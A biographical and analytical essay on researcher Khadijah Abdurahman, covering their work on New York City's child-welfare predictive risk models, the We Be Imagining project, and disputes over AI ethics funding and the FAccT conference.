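# Khadijah Abdurahman: from research on child-welfare technology to editing Logic(s)

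## Education, fellowships and the route into research

J. Khadijah Abdurahman is a writer, researcher and editor whose work concerns the use of data and prediction in New York City's child-welfare system. They founded We Be Imagining, a public-interest technology project at Columbia University, held research fellowships connected with New York University (NYU) and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and became editor in chief of the technology magazine Logic(s) in 2023. Several of their biographies begin with the word "abolitionist". Abdurahman wants to dismantle the child-welfare system in its present form rather than reform it. They have also researched technology and mass violence in the Horn of Africa since at least 2021.

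This work centres on the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), which investigates reports of child abuse and neglect in New York City and oversees foster care. A case starts with a call to the New York Statewide Central Register of Child Abuse and Maltreatment. Investigators must respond within twenty-four hours and then, as Abdurahman explains in *Birthing Predictions of Premature Death* (2022), an essay for the magazine then called Logic, they have forty-five to sixty days to look for credible evidence. If they find it, the case becomes "indicated", and the parent can no longer work in a school or a daycare. ACS receives about 55,000 calls each year. When it removes a child, it contracts with nonprofit organisations to place the child and manage the care under its supervision. The same nonprofits typically provide preventive services, such as parenting classes or therapy, to families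 whose children remain at home. The number of children in foster care in the city fell from nearly 50,000 in 1995 to fewer than 8,000 in early 2020, according to an ACS press release that Abdurahman cites in *Calculating the Souls of Black Folk* (2021), a law-journal article.

A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses past records to score how likely a family or child is to have a given outcome. Its developers study old cases to find which recorded details tended to go with that outcome, and the model combines the same details of a new case into a score. The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls that report abuse or neglect. After David Hansell became ACS commissioner in 2017, he commissioned academics from NYU and the City University of New York to build a model that would estimate, in Abdurahman's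 description, how likely a family with an ACS case was to face another investigation within six months. The choice of outcome matters because the agency can open another investigation whether or not anyone has harmed a child. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* reports that a family's neighbourhood, age and mental health are among the details that can lead to closer scrutiny of a case.

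### From a foster-care case to a research subject

Abdurahman encountered this system as a foster parent, years before writing about it. This account comes from their 2022 essay and gives only their side of a dispute. ACS had removed four children of a relative and placed them with Abdurahman in kinship foster care, in which a family member raises the children. A nonprofit agency supervised the household, and Abdurahman wanted to adopt mainly because adoption would end the supervision. Abdurahman writes that the agency would not finalise the adoptions or give a reason, and would not let them seek private evaluations and services for the children. They filed a formal complaint with ACS.

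A couple of weeks later, a supervisor at the agency called Abdurahman and said caseworkers had seen them beat one of the children outside the agency's building. The supervisor told Abdurahman to bring the child back for a physical check. Abdurahman saw the call as retaliation and had a hospital doctor examine the children that same day and sign a letter for each stating that the child was in good health. When investigators came to the door at two in the morning, Abdurahman took notes in front of them, then used Google Street View to show that the side of the building facing the cab was boarded up. Abdurahman later sent a notarised file on the agency to their local and state representatives.

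The state register eventually ruled the allegation unsubstantiated, meaning that investigators did not establish credible evidence of abuse, and Abdurahman completed the adoptions over the next two years. The ruling does not establish the agency's motive. Retaliation remains Abdurahman's inference, though the timing and the boarded-up wall give it some support.

Two features of the episode explain Abdurahman's later research. First, even a sealed, unsubstantiated allegation stays on file, and investigators can reopen it when a new case begins. Second, clinics and caseworkers had turned much of the family's life into data, logging diagnoses, rescheduled appointments, remarks on the children's appearance and behaviour, and their own impressions of whether Abdurahman was complying.

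Abdurahman writes that none of this had interested them as a subject until 2018, when they read *Automating Inequality* by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. One of its case studies covers the Allegheny tool, and Eubanks uses the term "digital poorhouse" for the data systems that sort, monitor and discipline poor people who use public services. The book gave Abdurahman a framework for something they had already lived through. During their years of conflict with the foster agency, they had also taught themselves to read its tax documents and trace its board members and funders. Their later writing on ACS draws on the same kind of material, especially contracts and funding terms.

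### An independent researcher

Abdurahman's published biographies don't name a degree or a university where they studied. In July 2020, the podcast Champagne Sharks (2020) introduced them as a guest who was an independent researcher on predictive analytics in child welfare and the director of We Be Imagining. It also listed them as co-founder of Word2RI, an oral history archive on racial justice and gentrification on Roosevelt Island in New York, and as a visiting researcher and lecturer in the Milstein Program at Cornell Tech, whose campus is on the island.

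Two years later, with more institutional affiliations, Abdurahman still spoke of being "permanently on the periphery" of the university in a conversation published in *Economies of Virtue* (2022), a collection edited by Thao Phan, Jake Goldenfein, Declan Kuch and Monique Mann. Some outside evidence for this comes from the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group that opposes much of current child-removal practice. In *The violence of family policing, in analog and digital form* (2022), the group wrote that family advocates had to fight to get Abdurahman onto an online panel about predictive analytics in the city's child-welfare system. The group is an ally, and it was guessing at motives when it said that supporters of the technology were afraid of what Abdurahman would say.

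### We Be Imagining

We Be Imagining was running by May 2020, the date of a podcast episode that Abdurahman later cited in the law-journal article. Columbia's Incite, a research institute, and the American Assembly, a public-affairs organisation at the university, housed the project, and the Assembly's trustees paid for it. Incite's *We Be Imagining* names a team of eleven and describes a partnership with community organisations in New York to widen the range of people whose knowledge counts. Wave Farm's *Black Siren Radio*, part of an archive of radio art, reproduces the project's own, more concrete statement of purpose, which was to "infuse academic discourse with the performance arts".

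The podcast came closest to ordinary research communication. The American Assembly lists 48 episodes of *We Be Imagining*, the most recent from 7 March 2022, with Abdurahman as host, sometimes joined by a co-host. Its stated theme was race, technology, surveillance, gender and disability in the Covid-19 era, and the episodes covered subjects well beyond New York. In one from June 2021, the researcher Zara Rahman discussed the fingerprints and other biometric data that aid organisations collect from Rohingya refugees. The organisations defend the practice as a guard against fraud, but according to the episode notes, this assumes the refugees are the likely cheats and ignores the intermediaries who handle the money. Abdurahman had reason to recognise the pattern, having seen a foster agency keep records on their household while they searched for records on the agency. Another episode, from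 March 2021, featured striking graduate workers at Columbia, which hosted the project, and asked listeners to contribute to the workers' hardship fund.

Black Siren Radio aired on WKCR, Columbia's radio station, for an hour on Monday, Thursday and Friday evenings. Abdurahman co-hosted the Monday show, which mixed music with news and interviews, with Maurice Ivy and Amiri Tulloch. On one programme, according to We Be Imagining's *Black Siren Radio*, a guest discussed the history of the Weeksville Heritage Center in Brooklyn and its bearing on present struggles for Black liberation. One series, modelled on the station's hip-hop shows of the 1990s, gave airtime to young musicians. The producers also made sound pieces, including "Mourning Good" (2020), a collage built around a 2017 talk by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. Stuhl (2022), in *Mourning Good*, identifies Mamie Till, Kendrick Lamar and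 2Pac among the other voices.

The third branch was an incubator, which grew out of dissatisfaction with pandemic video calls. We Be Imagining invited people to pitch alternatives to the webinar and new tools for digital storytelling. The first result, Science on Sundays, brought performers, activists and academics together in online events, and more than 100 people took part over three weeks. One evening paired UCLA physicists, explaining why wine forms "tears" on a glass, with a dance about how people use alcohol in bad relationships. Other incubator projects included an event with HitchHiker, a browser extension by the artist Todd Anderson for staging live performances on top of other people's websites, and *Snap*, a photography zine that neta bomani and Ritu Ghiya made with the incubator's sponsorship. Little of this work dealt directly with child welfare, but it brought Abdurahman a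 network and an audience, and it led to a partnership with the magazine Logic on a special issue.

### 2021: the Otherwise School and the Brownsville events

On 23 April 2021, Abdurahman presented their child-welfare research in an online talk, University of Michigan's *Predicting Prevention* (2021), in conversation with Christian Sandvig, who directs the university's Center for Ethics, Society, and Computing. According to the abstract, which Sandvig (2021) circulated in *Webinar TODAY*, agencies had responded to the public outcry over the Allegheny tool by presenting prediction as a way to direct preventive services to communities at risk. Abdurahman proposed to look beyond the familiar criticism of biased data and ask what these systems build up inside an agency once they are in place. Abdurahman used "Predicting Prevention" as a heading in the law-journal article three months later.

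That summer they launched "The Otherwise School: Tools and Techniques of Counter-Fascism" with Inquilab, Sucheta Ghoshal's group in the Department of Human Centered Design and Engineering at the University of Washington. We Be Imagining announced a six-week programme of talks and workshops in which participants would also prototype tools. Twelve participants would receive $2,000 each, and every applicant would have a chance to publish in a special edition of *Interactions*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The first class focused on Tigray and Oromia in Ethiopia, on India, and on the Black US South, so the school was as much part of Abdurahman's work on the Horn of Africa as of the research on ACS.

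The Assembling Voices fellowship was the post most directly concerned with ACS. Abdurahman proposed a series of events in Brownsville, Brooklyn, for the people ACS had most affected. The American Assembly chose Abdurahman for the programme's first cohort, which began on 1 September 2021. Fellows received $25,000 to design public events that would bring people together around a social problem. The programme could last up to two years, according to CTMD's call for applicants, *Apply to the Assembling Voices Resident Fellows Program!* The Assembly set no minimum educational requirement, which suited Abdurahman, who had no listed degree.

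The *Abolish ACS Fashion Show* series, which Abdurahman organised, took place in 2021 and 2022, according to Incite's account of the same name. The events combined political education and organising with mutual aid, in which neighbours help one another outside official channels. They also supported a community-designed mural that celebrated Black family life and called for the abolition of what Incite calls the "Family Regulation System". Incite gives no attendance figures and does not describe any effect on ACS.

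In Samudzi and Abdurahman's *To Abolish Family Policing*, an interview with the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, Abdurahman explained that Brownsville was chosen because it has one of the city's highest poverty rates and one of its highest rates of investigation and removal. They cited an ACS deputy commissioner's estimate, based on the years 2010 to 2014, that roughly one in three Brownsville children would go through an investigation before turning eighteen. One of the campaign's first signs read "They separate children at the border of Brownsville, too", alluding to the separation of migrant families at the US–Mexico border.

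### The AI Now and UCLA fellowships

The remaining posts are harder to date. The July 2021 article lists Abdurahman as a Tech Impact Fellow at the AI Now Institute, a centre at NYU that studies the social consequences of artificial intelligence. The biography attached to the Roberts interview, conducted in the weeks before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, gives the title as Tech Impact Network Research Fellow at AI Now, in partnership with UCLA's Center for Critical Internet Inquiry and UWA Law School. Haymarket Books used the same wording for a panel on the war in Ethiopia. But the contributor note in *Economies of Virtue* mentions only the UCLA centre, as does NCCPR in August 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Khadijah Abdurahman*, a later biography, lists AI Now and UCLA as separate past fellowships. This may have been a single appointment with several hosts, but two overlapping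 appointments would fit the biographies about as well.

The fellowship money paid for research time, which the biographies say went to predictive analytics in New York's child-welfare system and the role of technology in mass atrocities in the Horn of Africa. In the *Economies of Virtue* conversation, Abdurahman said that Columbia, NYU and UCLA set no deadlines and required no meetings. They traced the support to two scholars who had come forward after Abdurahman's 2020 essay on AI ethics. Abdurahman also said they would have to find new funding for 2023, which suggests that the fellowship money ran out at about the end of 2022. By then they were already the incoming editor of Logic(s).

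## The argument about New York City's child-welfare algorithms

*Calculating the Souls of Black Folk*, whose title Abdurahman adapted from W. E. B. Du Bois, appeared in the Columbia Journal of Race and Law Forum in July 2021. Abdurahman argues that the child-welfare system works as a form of policing. In their account, a 2018 federal law pays agencies to enrol families in preventive services, enrolment produces records about those families, and the records are used in models that predict which families will come to the agency's attention again. They conclude that making the models fairer helps an agency run this system and does nothing to end it. The claims about data have held up best. The claim about policing and the conclusion about fairness depend much more on what one thinks child-protection agencies are for.

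### Policing and preventive services

The comparison with policing starts from what investigators do. Caseworkers demand entry to homes without a warrant and strip-search children for bruises, while parents hear no Miranda warning and are not guaranteed a lawyer when an investigation opens. ACS also adapted ChildStat, one of its management systems, from the New York Police Department's CompStat. Abdurahman used the term "family regulation system" in 2021 and "family policing" in their 2022 essay. Glaberson (2024) writes in *The Epistemic Injustice of Algorithmic Family Policing* that many people credit "family policing" to Victoria Copeland and Brianna Harvey.

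ACS and other agencies respond that investigations are a crucial part of protecting children from harm, and the law requires ACS to investigate the reports it receives. The comparison is stronger on methods than on purpose. For *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (2025), the social-work researcher Ashleigh Washington interviewed thirteen Black parents. One recalled that within days ACS had offered three options: preventive services, the same services under court supervision, or removal of the child. Thirteen interviews can't show how common this is, but the account explains why critics doubt that services described as "voluntary" really are.

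ACS and its critics agree that there is a racial pattern in child removals. The Bronx Defenders (2025), who represent parents, report that 1,230 of the 1,374 children ACS removed in 2023 were Black or Latine, and that the agency's leaders have acknowledged a role for racism and implicit bias. Abdurahman goes further, writing that the forcible transfer of children into ACS foster care may amount to genocide under Article 2(e) of the Genocide Convention if a formal review can demonstrate an intent to destroy the group, at least in part. They want a citizens' tribunal to examine why ACS removed so many Black children and how many went to homes outside their culture, and they leave both questions open in the article. Removal figures cannot establish intent by themselves, and placing a child with relatives would not ordinarily transfer the child to another group. The argument about prediction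 does not depend on the genocide charge.

The law in the second step is the Family First Prevention Services Act. Federal foster-care funding had depended on family income, and in some states as few as 38 per cent of children in care qualified. The Act dropped the income test for preventive services and offered states matching funds for any "candidate for foster care". A candidate is a child at imminent risk of removal who could stay safely at home with help, and states decide who qualifies. Abdurahman infers that an agency now has no financial reason to classify a family as anything other than at risk.

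In 2019, ACS investigated over 84,000 children and removed 4 per cent of them, or roughly 3,400, while more than 45,000 children were in preventive services. Abdurahman compares that last number with the nearly 50,000 children in foster care in the mid-1990s. The comparison is a fair measure of how many households the agency supervises but a misleading measure of harm, because a family under supervision still has its children. The shift from foster care to services has continued. The NYC Administration for Children’s Services (2025) puts the foster-care population below 6,500 and reports a 20 per cent rise, within a few months, in families using services. ACS has spent more than $300 million a year on preventive services, about as much as on investigations, according to Defector, an online magazine.

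Abdurahman overstates the point about money in one place. Under the Act, states must try Medicaid and other sources before they claim federal prevention funds. Since Medicaid typically covers the therapies involved, Abdurahman concludes that only data collection and predictive modelling remain in the Act's core section, yet they note an exception in a footnote, for information services for relatives who raise children. The Act also can't explain why ACS took up prediction, because work on it began before the Act passed. Weiner and Chor, who worked on the models at Chapin Hall, a research centre at the University of Chicago, date the planning to 2015–2016 and the first models to 2016–2017 in *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (2019).

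### How a home visit becomes data

Abdurahman insists that Eubanks's "digital poorhouse" is not a metaphor, because it consists of devices, software subscriptions, databases and contracts. Critics who focus on biased data can miss these.

The 2022 essay describes how data from home visits reaches government databases. Caseworkers from the nonprofits that provide preventive services carry tablets running SafeMeasures, a subscription dashboard. It gives them structured prompts because algorithms cannot use much of the caseworkers' traditional shorthand. A GPS sensor also tracks the caseworkers so that managers can see who spends too long on a visit. The tablet uploads the entries to city and state databases, where they can become training data. These databases include CONNECTIONS, New York State's system of record for child-welfare cases. Under the law as of 2021, the state kept a case with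 credible evidence of maltreatment on file until the youngest child named in it turned 28, so a woman's childhood record could still be there when she became a mother.

ACS bought SafeMeasures in April 2017 for $1.4 million, without competing bids. The seller was the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, a nonprofit that has since become Evident Change. After the first predictive model, ACS issued a "concept paper" that made data collection a key deliverable for its contractors. Abdurahman concludes from this that funding terms shape what agencies collect more than policy reports do. This is the essay's most useful addition to the article, because other researchers can use it to decide where to look.

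A family that accepts preventive services adds to the record that ACS uses to score it. Abdurahman quotes a 2017 report by Kroll, the firm that New York State had chosen to monitor ACS. Kroll reported that each model used about 170 data points, including the number of times a family had received preventive services. Washington later found from ACS's technical documents that the model for families in preventive services used at least seventy data points from caseworkers' assessments, which cover mental health and coping, and at least twenty-one more from enrolment in therapy-focused programmes.

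Two of Abdurahman's other concerns about the data have not come true in the tools that ACS has disclosed. Abdurahman feared that SafeMeasures would move decisions to an outside organisation beyond public accountability. Weiner and Chor did list the SafeMeasures dashboard as an intended use for predictions of repeat reports. But when the journalist Todd Feathers requested documents on the "Safe Measures predictive models" in *Safe Measures documentation* (2021), ACS replied that it had found none. NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the city's latest disclosure, names no vendor for any ACS tool. SafeMeasures seems to have gathered and displayed information, while agency staff and academic partners built the models. Abdurahman also expected ACS to follow Kroll's recommendation to draw on police and public-housing records, but the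 city says the models use only ACS's own administrative data.

However, ACS is considering using generative AI to analyse caseworkers' free-text notes, according to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *From Data to Intervention* (2025).

### The models ACS built

Abdurahman wrote the 2021 article with little help from the Administration for Children's Services (ACS). They relied on a records request that they credit in a footnote to Beryl Lipton of MuckRock, a site for filing and publishing such requests. In *Predictive analytics at NYC Administration for Children’s Services* (2019), Lipton asked for code, training data, audits and contracts, among other records. ACS extended its deadline three times and, after nine months, released three redacted documents. It withheld the algorithm, saying disclosure "could endanger the life or safety of any person". A broader request by Feathers, *Child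 welfare predictive analytics systems* (2021), took nineteen months and produced twelve documents.

ACS began working on predictive modelling earlier than Abdurahman's chronology suggests. In the 2022 essay, Abdurahman dates the turn to algorithms from Hansell's arrival in 2017, after the killing of a six-year-old boy whose family ACS had investigated. But one of Lipton's three documents, an ACS letter on building capacity for predictive modelling, is dated 24 May 2016. Gladys Carrión was then commissioner, and that same month she told a White House event that predictive analytics "scares the hell out of me". Hansell later put prediction to use.

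ACS began using the repeat-investigation model in 2017 for families in preventive services and later renamed it the repeat maltreatment model. Its current versions predict an "indicated" investigation, one backed by credible evidence, within twenty-four months. This target is narrower than any new investigation but still includes neglect. Richard Wexler of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform points out that if investigators mistake poverty for neglect and the family is still poor a year later, they may make the same mistake again, and the model will count as accurate.

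ACS introduced a separate severe-harm model in May 2018. It estimates the likelihood of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within twenty-four months, and ACS uses it to select about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 annual investigations for quality review. Poverty is harder to mistake for physical or sexual abuse, but the agency's own findings still determine which allegations count as substantiated. This is the model in which The Markup counted 279 variables. In 2019, Weiner and Chor listed the child's race among about 200 predictors. An ACS report that The Markup obtained describes a model that excludes race but includes "partial proxies" for it, such as geography. ACS has since replaced the training cases from 2013 and 2014 with cases from 2012 to 2022.

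In the data in Weiner and Chor's slides, 5.7 per cent of children later had a substantiated severe-harm allegation. At the slides' example threshold, the model flagged half of those children and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the rest. Among 1,000 children, it would flag about 28 of the 57 or so with such an allegation, along with about 113 others. About 80 per cent of its flags would be wrong, compared with about 94 per cent of random picks. ACS uses a stricter cut-off in practice, but it still concluded in an internal audit that the predictions were more likely to be incorrect than correct. It also found that the model performed better than the agency's earlier selection rules, such as choosing cases with a child under one.

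ACS's main defence is that such an error leads only to a review. Kroll made a similar point in 2017, writing that ACS wanted to offer services to high-need families and that models for screening removals raised difficult questions about false positives. Abdurahman reads this as advice on avoiding scrutiny. That is a plausible reading of the motive, but an unnecessary review does less damage than an unnecessary removal. A review can still do harm, because reviewers can direct investigators to interview relatives or consult the agency's lawyers. ACS does not tell families or their attorneys that the model has flagged a case, so Abdurahman's complaint that families have no way to contest a score still holds.

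Ravi Shroff, the NYU researcher who helped build the repeat-report model, was more cautious than Abdurahman's treatment suggests. In the 2017 paper that Abdurahman quotes, Shroff warned against applying a model to a population unlike the one its data came from, and reported that ACS had promised to score only children already in its system. In a talk that year, *Stats and the City*, Shroff said predictive tools should aid human decisions, not replace them. Abdurahman's better objection is that Shroff proposed to improve biased data collection without discussing why so many of the records concern poor Black families.

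They also object that ACS's ethics advisers had no power to enforce their views. Weiner and Chor describe an internal committee that could reject any model, but the group that made ethical recommendations was separate and had no veto.

The city's disclosure for 2025 covers six ACS tools.

| Tool | First used | What it estimates | How ACS uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol (the severe-harm model) | May 2018 | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse within 24 months | Selects cases for quality review |
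| Prevention Score Card | September 2021 | Indicated investigation within 24 months of starting services | Groups service providers by their families' risk, for fair comparison |
| Housing Prioritization | April 2023 | Application for homeless shelter within 12 months | Helps to direct 100 housing vouchers |
| Caseloads Projection | July 2024 | Open investigations in each borough | Plans staffing |
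| Service Utilization Model | January 2025 | Indicated investigation within 24 months of services ending | Finds low-risk families and checks how long they stay in services |
| Family Team Conference Model | February 2025 | Indicated investigation within 24 months | Sends ACS specialists to planning meetings with higher-risk families |

Four of the six algorithms score families in preventive services. This strongly supports Abdurahman's central empirical claim, made when far less was public, that prediction would grow alongside prevention. The vouchers offer families something material, but 100 is very few for a city this size. Abdurahman also dismissed as empty ACS's promise not to score the general child population. The agency has kept that promise so far, but it has extended the severe-harm model to cases it handles through CARES, a track separate from investigations.

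Critics call the city's list imperfect, according to Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026). Abdurahman is sceptical of disclosure, objecting that demands for transparency leave the state's authority unchallenged. But disclosure has still helped Abdurahman's argument, because most of the evidence for the growth of prediction in preventive services comes from disclosure laws and records requests.

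### Fairness and "Get Out mathematics"

The fairness, accountability and transparency framework tests automated systems for biased results, clear responsibility and openness to inspection. Abdurahman accepts it as a narrow set of methods for judging a tool's effects, but objects that it leaves the tool's purpose unquestioned. Glaberson, a former family defence lawyer, adopts this argument and warns that a debate confined to bias and transparency can miss the underlying structure.

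The 2022 essay gives the example of two mothers in Allegheny County who have the same diagnosis and the same course of therapy. Suppose someone reports each of them for the same alleged neglect. One attends a Medicaid-funded clinic, whose records reach the government. The other pays a private therapist, who has no contractual duty to share records. The Allegheny tool combines linked administrative records into a score from 1 to 20. As Abdurahman describes it, the tool would record a history of mental illness for the first mother and none for the second. If the model counts that history as a risk factor, the first mother gets the higher score. A high enough score produces a default recommendation to investigate, which a supervisor can override.

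A developer could correct the difference by obtaining the private records, which would make the scores more accurate but put the second mother under surveillance too. Dropping the variable would treat the women alike but leave the rest of the system in place. The example does not apply directly to New York, where the models use only ACS data. Caseworkers there supply the mental-health information, often after parents sign medical releases under pressure, according to Washington's interviews.

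Abdurahman calls their refusal of both corrections "Get Out mathematics." The phrase, which involves no formula, joins Jordan Peele's film *Get Out* to the scholar Katherine McKittrick's proposal to "count it out" differently. Abdurahman argues that official statistics record some of what agencies do to Black families but never how people act for themselves or escape, and that any honest count has to begin from that omission. Even a model with no errors would not satisfy them, because they deny that anyone can calculate a family's future from its records. They expect pragmatists to find this frivolous. The argument explains why better accuracy would not answer their objection, but it doesn't help a call screener decide what to do about a report.

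Research on racial disparities is more favourable to the tools than the 2022 essay suggests. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared Allegheny referrals before and after the tool was introduced in August 2016. Beforehand, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to send a referral for investigation if it involved a Black child than if it involved a White child. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points and cut the gap in removals within three months by nearly half, or about 1.7 points. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, which is a reason to want replication. Some independent work is also favourable. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a trial by Grimon and Mills, who gave workers elsewhere randomised access to a risk score and found fewer child hospitalisations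 for injury and smaller racial disparities, though few of the children were Black. Washington, a critic of such tools, cites a 2024 study by Martin Eiermann that found no increase in disparities for Black children.

*A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System* (2022), however, modelled the adoption of a tool already used elsewhere and found that it would not necessarily improve racial equity or change the number of young people in care as intended. California abandoned a statewide pilot after a state report concluded that it would not make children safer and could worsen bias.

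The essay also asserts that no evidence shows higher rates of abuse in Black families, which is too strong. Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise studies that find racial differences in the risk of maltreatment, closely tied to poverty. In some, the gaps shrink or reverse once researchers account for income. They also cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment, so discrimination seems to matter as well as poverty.

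None of this refutes the last step of Abdurahman's argument, because an agency could investigate Black and White families at equal rates and still investigate far too many. But if the Allegheny result is right, a reform that Abdurahman treats as management kept some Black families together, which is an important benefit. Abolition is harder to defend if prediction can find children in danger whom workers would otherwise miss. The think tank FREOPP argues that it can, since earlier reports, police calls and emergency-room visits may look minor separately but alarming together. Discussing the boy's killing in 2016, Abdurahman answers that his mother needed psychiatric care and stable housing, and that ACS came and went without providing help. That is a serious answer for that family, but it leaves open who should step in when a violent parent refuses help.

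New York has no direct evidence on whether its reviews protect anyone. ACS told The Markup that it had not studied the reviews' effect on cases and that an experiment was not feasible, although Grimon and Mills ran one elsewhere.

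## The dispute with AI ethics over methods and money

Most researchers who try to make automated systems fairer belong to the field of AI ethics. Abdurahman attacked the field in "On the Moral Collapse of AI Ethics", an essay published on Medium on 8 December 2020, seven months before the law-journal article. The dispute has also been about money. Abdurahman has pressed other researchers to refuse certain funders in public, while accepting grants whose origins Abdurahman objects to.

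### The 2020 essay and the work on Ethiopia

Six days before the essay appeared, Google forced out Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who co-led its ethical AI team. MIT Technology Review (2020) traces her exit to a long disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models, a line of research central to Google's business. Google said she had resigned, but Gebru said it had fired her. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 others had signed a petition denouncing the dismissal.

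The essay refers to work that Abdurahman and Gebru had done together on disinformation and hate speech in Ethiopia. It also objects to the way elite institutions decide who represents Black Americans. Hiring more Black researchers would not settle that objection, because the same institutions would still be choosing them. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, cite the essay for the broader claim that AI ethics reinforces white supremacy instead of checking corporate power. Gebru's exit is good evidence that a company can hire a critic and part with her over her criticism, but it is not enough to support a claim about the whole field.

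Abdurahman's objection to the field's methods is clearer in *Beacons*, the special issue of Logic they edited. The introduction to their interview there with the scholar SA Smythe criticises research on algorithmic bias for using race mainly to measure harm. It argues that racial hierarchies shape computer systems from the design stage onwards, and that constantly measuring harm presents Black people as objects of suffering with no politics of their own. This is a fair warning about what a bias audit leaves out, but Abdurahman also needs measurements of harm, and used one to explain why they held events in Brownsville. They do not appear to have made any direct public statement on AI safety or the risk of human extinction from it.

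Abdurahman continued to write about Ethiopia, publishing "Tigray, Oromia, and The Ethiopian Empire" with Ayantu Tibeso in The Funambulist, a magazine about the politics of space and bodies. Tigray was at the centre of a war from 2020 to 2022. The magazine's contributor page for Tibeso describes a UCLA doctoral student who studies Oromo knowledge and how gaps in the archives shape Ethiopia's national narratives. The magazine also held an event on the subject with Abdurahman, Tibeso and Zoé Samudzi, who interviewed Dorothy Roberts with Abdurahman.

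Gebru later returned to the problem of online speech in Ethiopia at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she founded. DAIR's *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content* presents a 2025 study of the expertise moderators needed during the Tigray war and what the platforms provided instead. Gebru worked on the study with a team that included journalists, activists and former content moderators. According to allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*, the team found that the platforms had prioritized superficial cultural awareness and skill in dominant languages. A researcher who only tested a moderation model for biased outputs could easily miss these failures of staffing and priorities.

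### The UCLA withdrawals

In November 2021, UCLA's Institute for Technology, Law & Policy hosted a conference called "Power and Accountability in Tech". Abdurahman was affiliated with UCLA but was not invited to speak. They discovered that the institute had money from the Charles Koch Foundation, which supports libertarian and free-market causes, and began contacting the speakers. Jake Goldenfein, a legal scholar in Melbourne, recalls in *Economies of Virtue* that Abdurahman contacted him to point out that the foundation had given $4 million. His web search suggested that other philanthropies had also contributed, bringing the institute's endowment to about $10 million. He adds that the foundation's grant documents were online at the time of the conference but did not turn up in more recent searches.

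Goldenfein and two other speakers, Lilly Irani and Alex Hanna, withdrew. Irani, an associate professor at the University of California, San Diego, organises with people who do small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Hanna, a sociologist, was then a research scientist on Google's ethical AI team.

Abdurahman thinks everyone in the field is implicated somewhere, and did not argue that other money was clean. They singled out Koch partly because they believe the foundation uses research grants systematically to build support for deregulation. They also did so because Koch money was not yet normal in technology policy, so scholars still had a chance of keeping it out. I expect this second, tactical reason to persuade more people than the first, since a field can refuse a funder much more easily before anyone's salary depends on it.

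As a relatively unknown scholar on the other side of the world, Goldenfein worried that nobody would notice his absence, and wondered whether to use his slot to talk about Koch and industry funding instead. That was a reasonable alternative, since it would have reached the people in the room. The case against it is that a critic on the programme helps an event look balanced whatever the critic says. Goldenfein decided to withdraw once Irani and Hanna had taken the lead. The choice was easier for Irani, who had spent a decade at meetings about digital labour and concluded that they changed nothing. She preferred to spend the three hours organising, and acknowledged that her job security helped.

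Abdurahman and Goldenfein discussed whether a public withdrawal was just virtue signalling. Abdurahman thought this a dangerous idea and replied that not every public moral decision is a performance. Irani's experience supports Abdurahman's position better than that reply does. When the institute first approached Irani, she suggested that it ask Meredith Whittaker, who had organised against a military contract while working at Google. Whittaker had already refused privately because of the Koch money, but Irani learned this only after Abdurahman contacted her. Abdurahman's messages led three people to change their plans.

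None of the four reported that the institute gave up any money, and some of Abdurahman's friends stayed on the programme. Refusals can also deprive an audience of an event. Abdurahman had earlier objected to another participant in a panel on tech-worker organising, where Hanna was also due to speak, and pulled out. The host, a public university, could not publicly disinvite anyone, so it cancelled the event.

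### Bright lines and the FAccT letter

Abdurahman calls for "bright lines", firm limits on what researchers will and will not do. A bright line applies to the group, so individuals do not have to judge each invitation alone. Irani added that a line is not permanent, because arguing over where to draw it prepares people to draw the next.

The police are one place where Abdurahman draws a line. They told Hanna that they could criticise Google and still have the conversation, but would not have been on the call if Hanna had worked for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. They admitted that Google's ties to the Department of Defense made this distinction less clear than it sounded.

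They wanted the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the field's main academic meeting, to take a position too. By Abdurahman's account, they and Irani were involved in a letter asking the organisers whether they supported the police and police research, and the organisers refused to rule out such support. Abdurahman had never attended FAccT but had a particular reason to distrust it, having learned that a developer of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool sat on its executive committee.

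Irani traces the letter instead to anger at a 2021 FAccT paper about hiring software. The paper reported an audit of a tool, made by the company pymetrics, that scores job applicants by their similarity to an employer's successful staff. According to Young and colleagues, pymetrics helped to fund the research and set the audit's scope, and four of the eight authors worked for the company. The tool passed the auditors' check against a US guideline that no race, sex or ethnic group should be selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate. The authors disclosed the arrangement and wrote that pymetrics had not altered the methods or results, but the company later marketed its product as "independently audited".

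Nineteen researchers, including Irani, Hanna and Whittaker, signed a private letter to FAccT's executive committee on 9 December 2021. According to Young and colleagues' summary, they complained about audits that the audited firms had sponsored and co-written, the lack of mandatory funding disclosure, and the dominance of mostly white institutions in the Global North. They also objected to papers on controversial technologies that lacked serious political analysis. That last complaint may have covered policing, but the summary does not mention the police. Abdurahman did not sign the letter, though Young and colleagues thank Abdurahman for joining the conversations around it. The demand about the police may have mattered more in those conversations than in the final text.

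It would also have been hard to apply. A ban on working for police forces is fairly clear, but "police research" could include studies that expose what police technology does.

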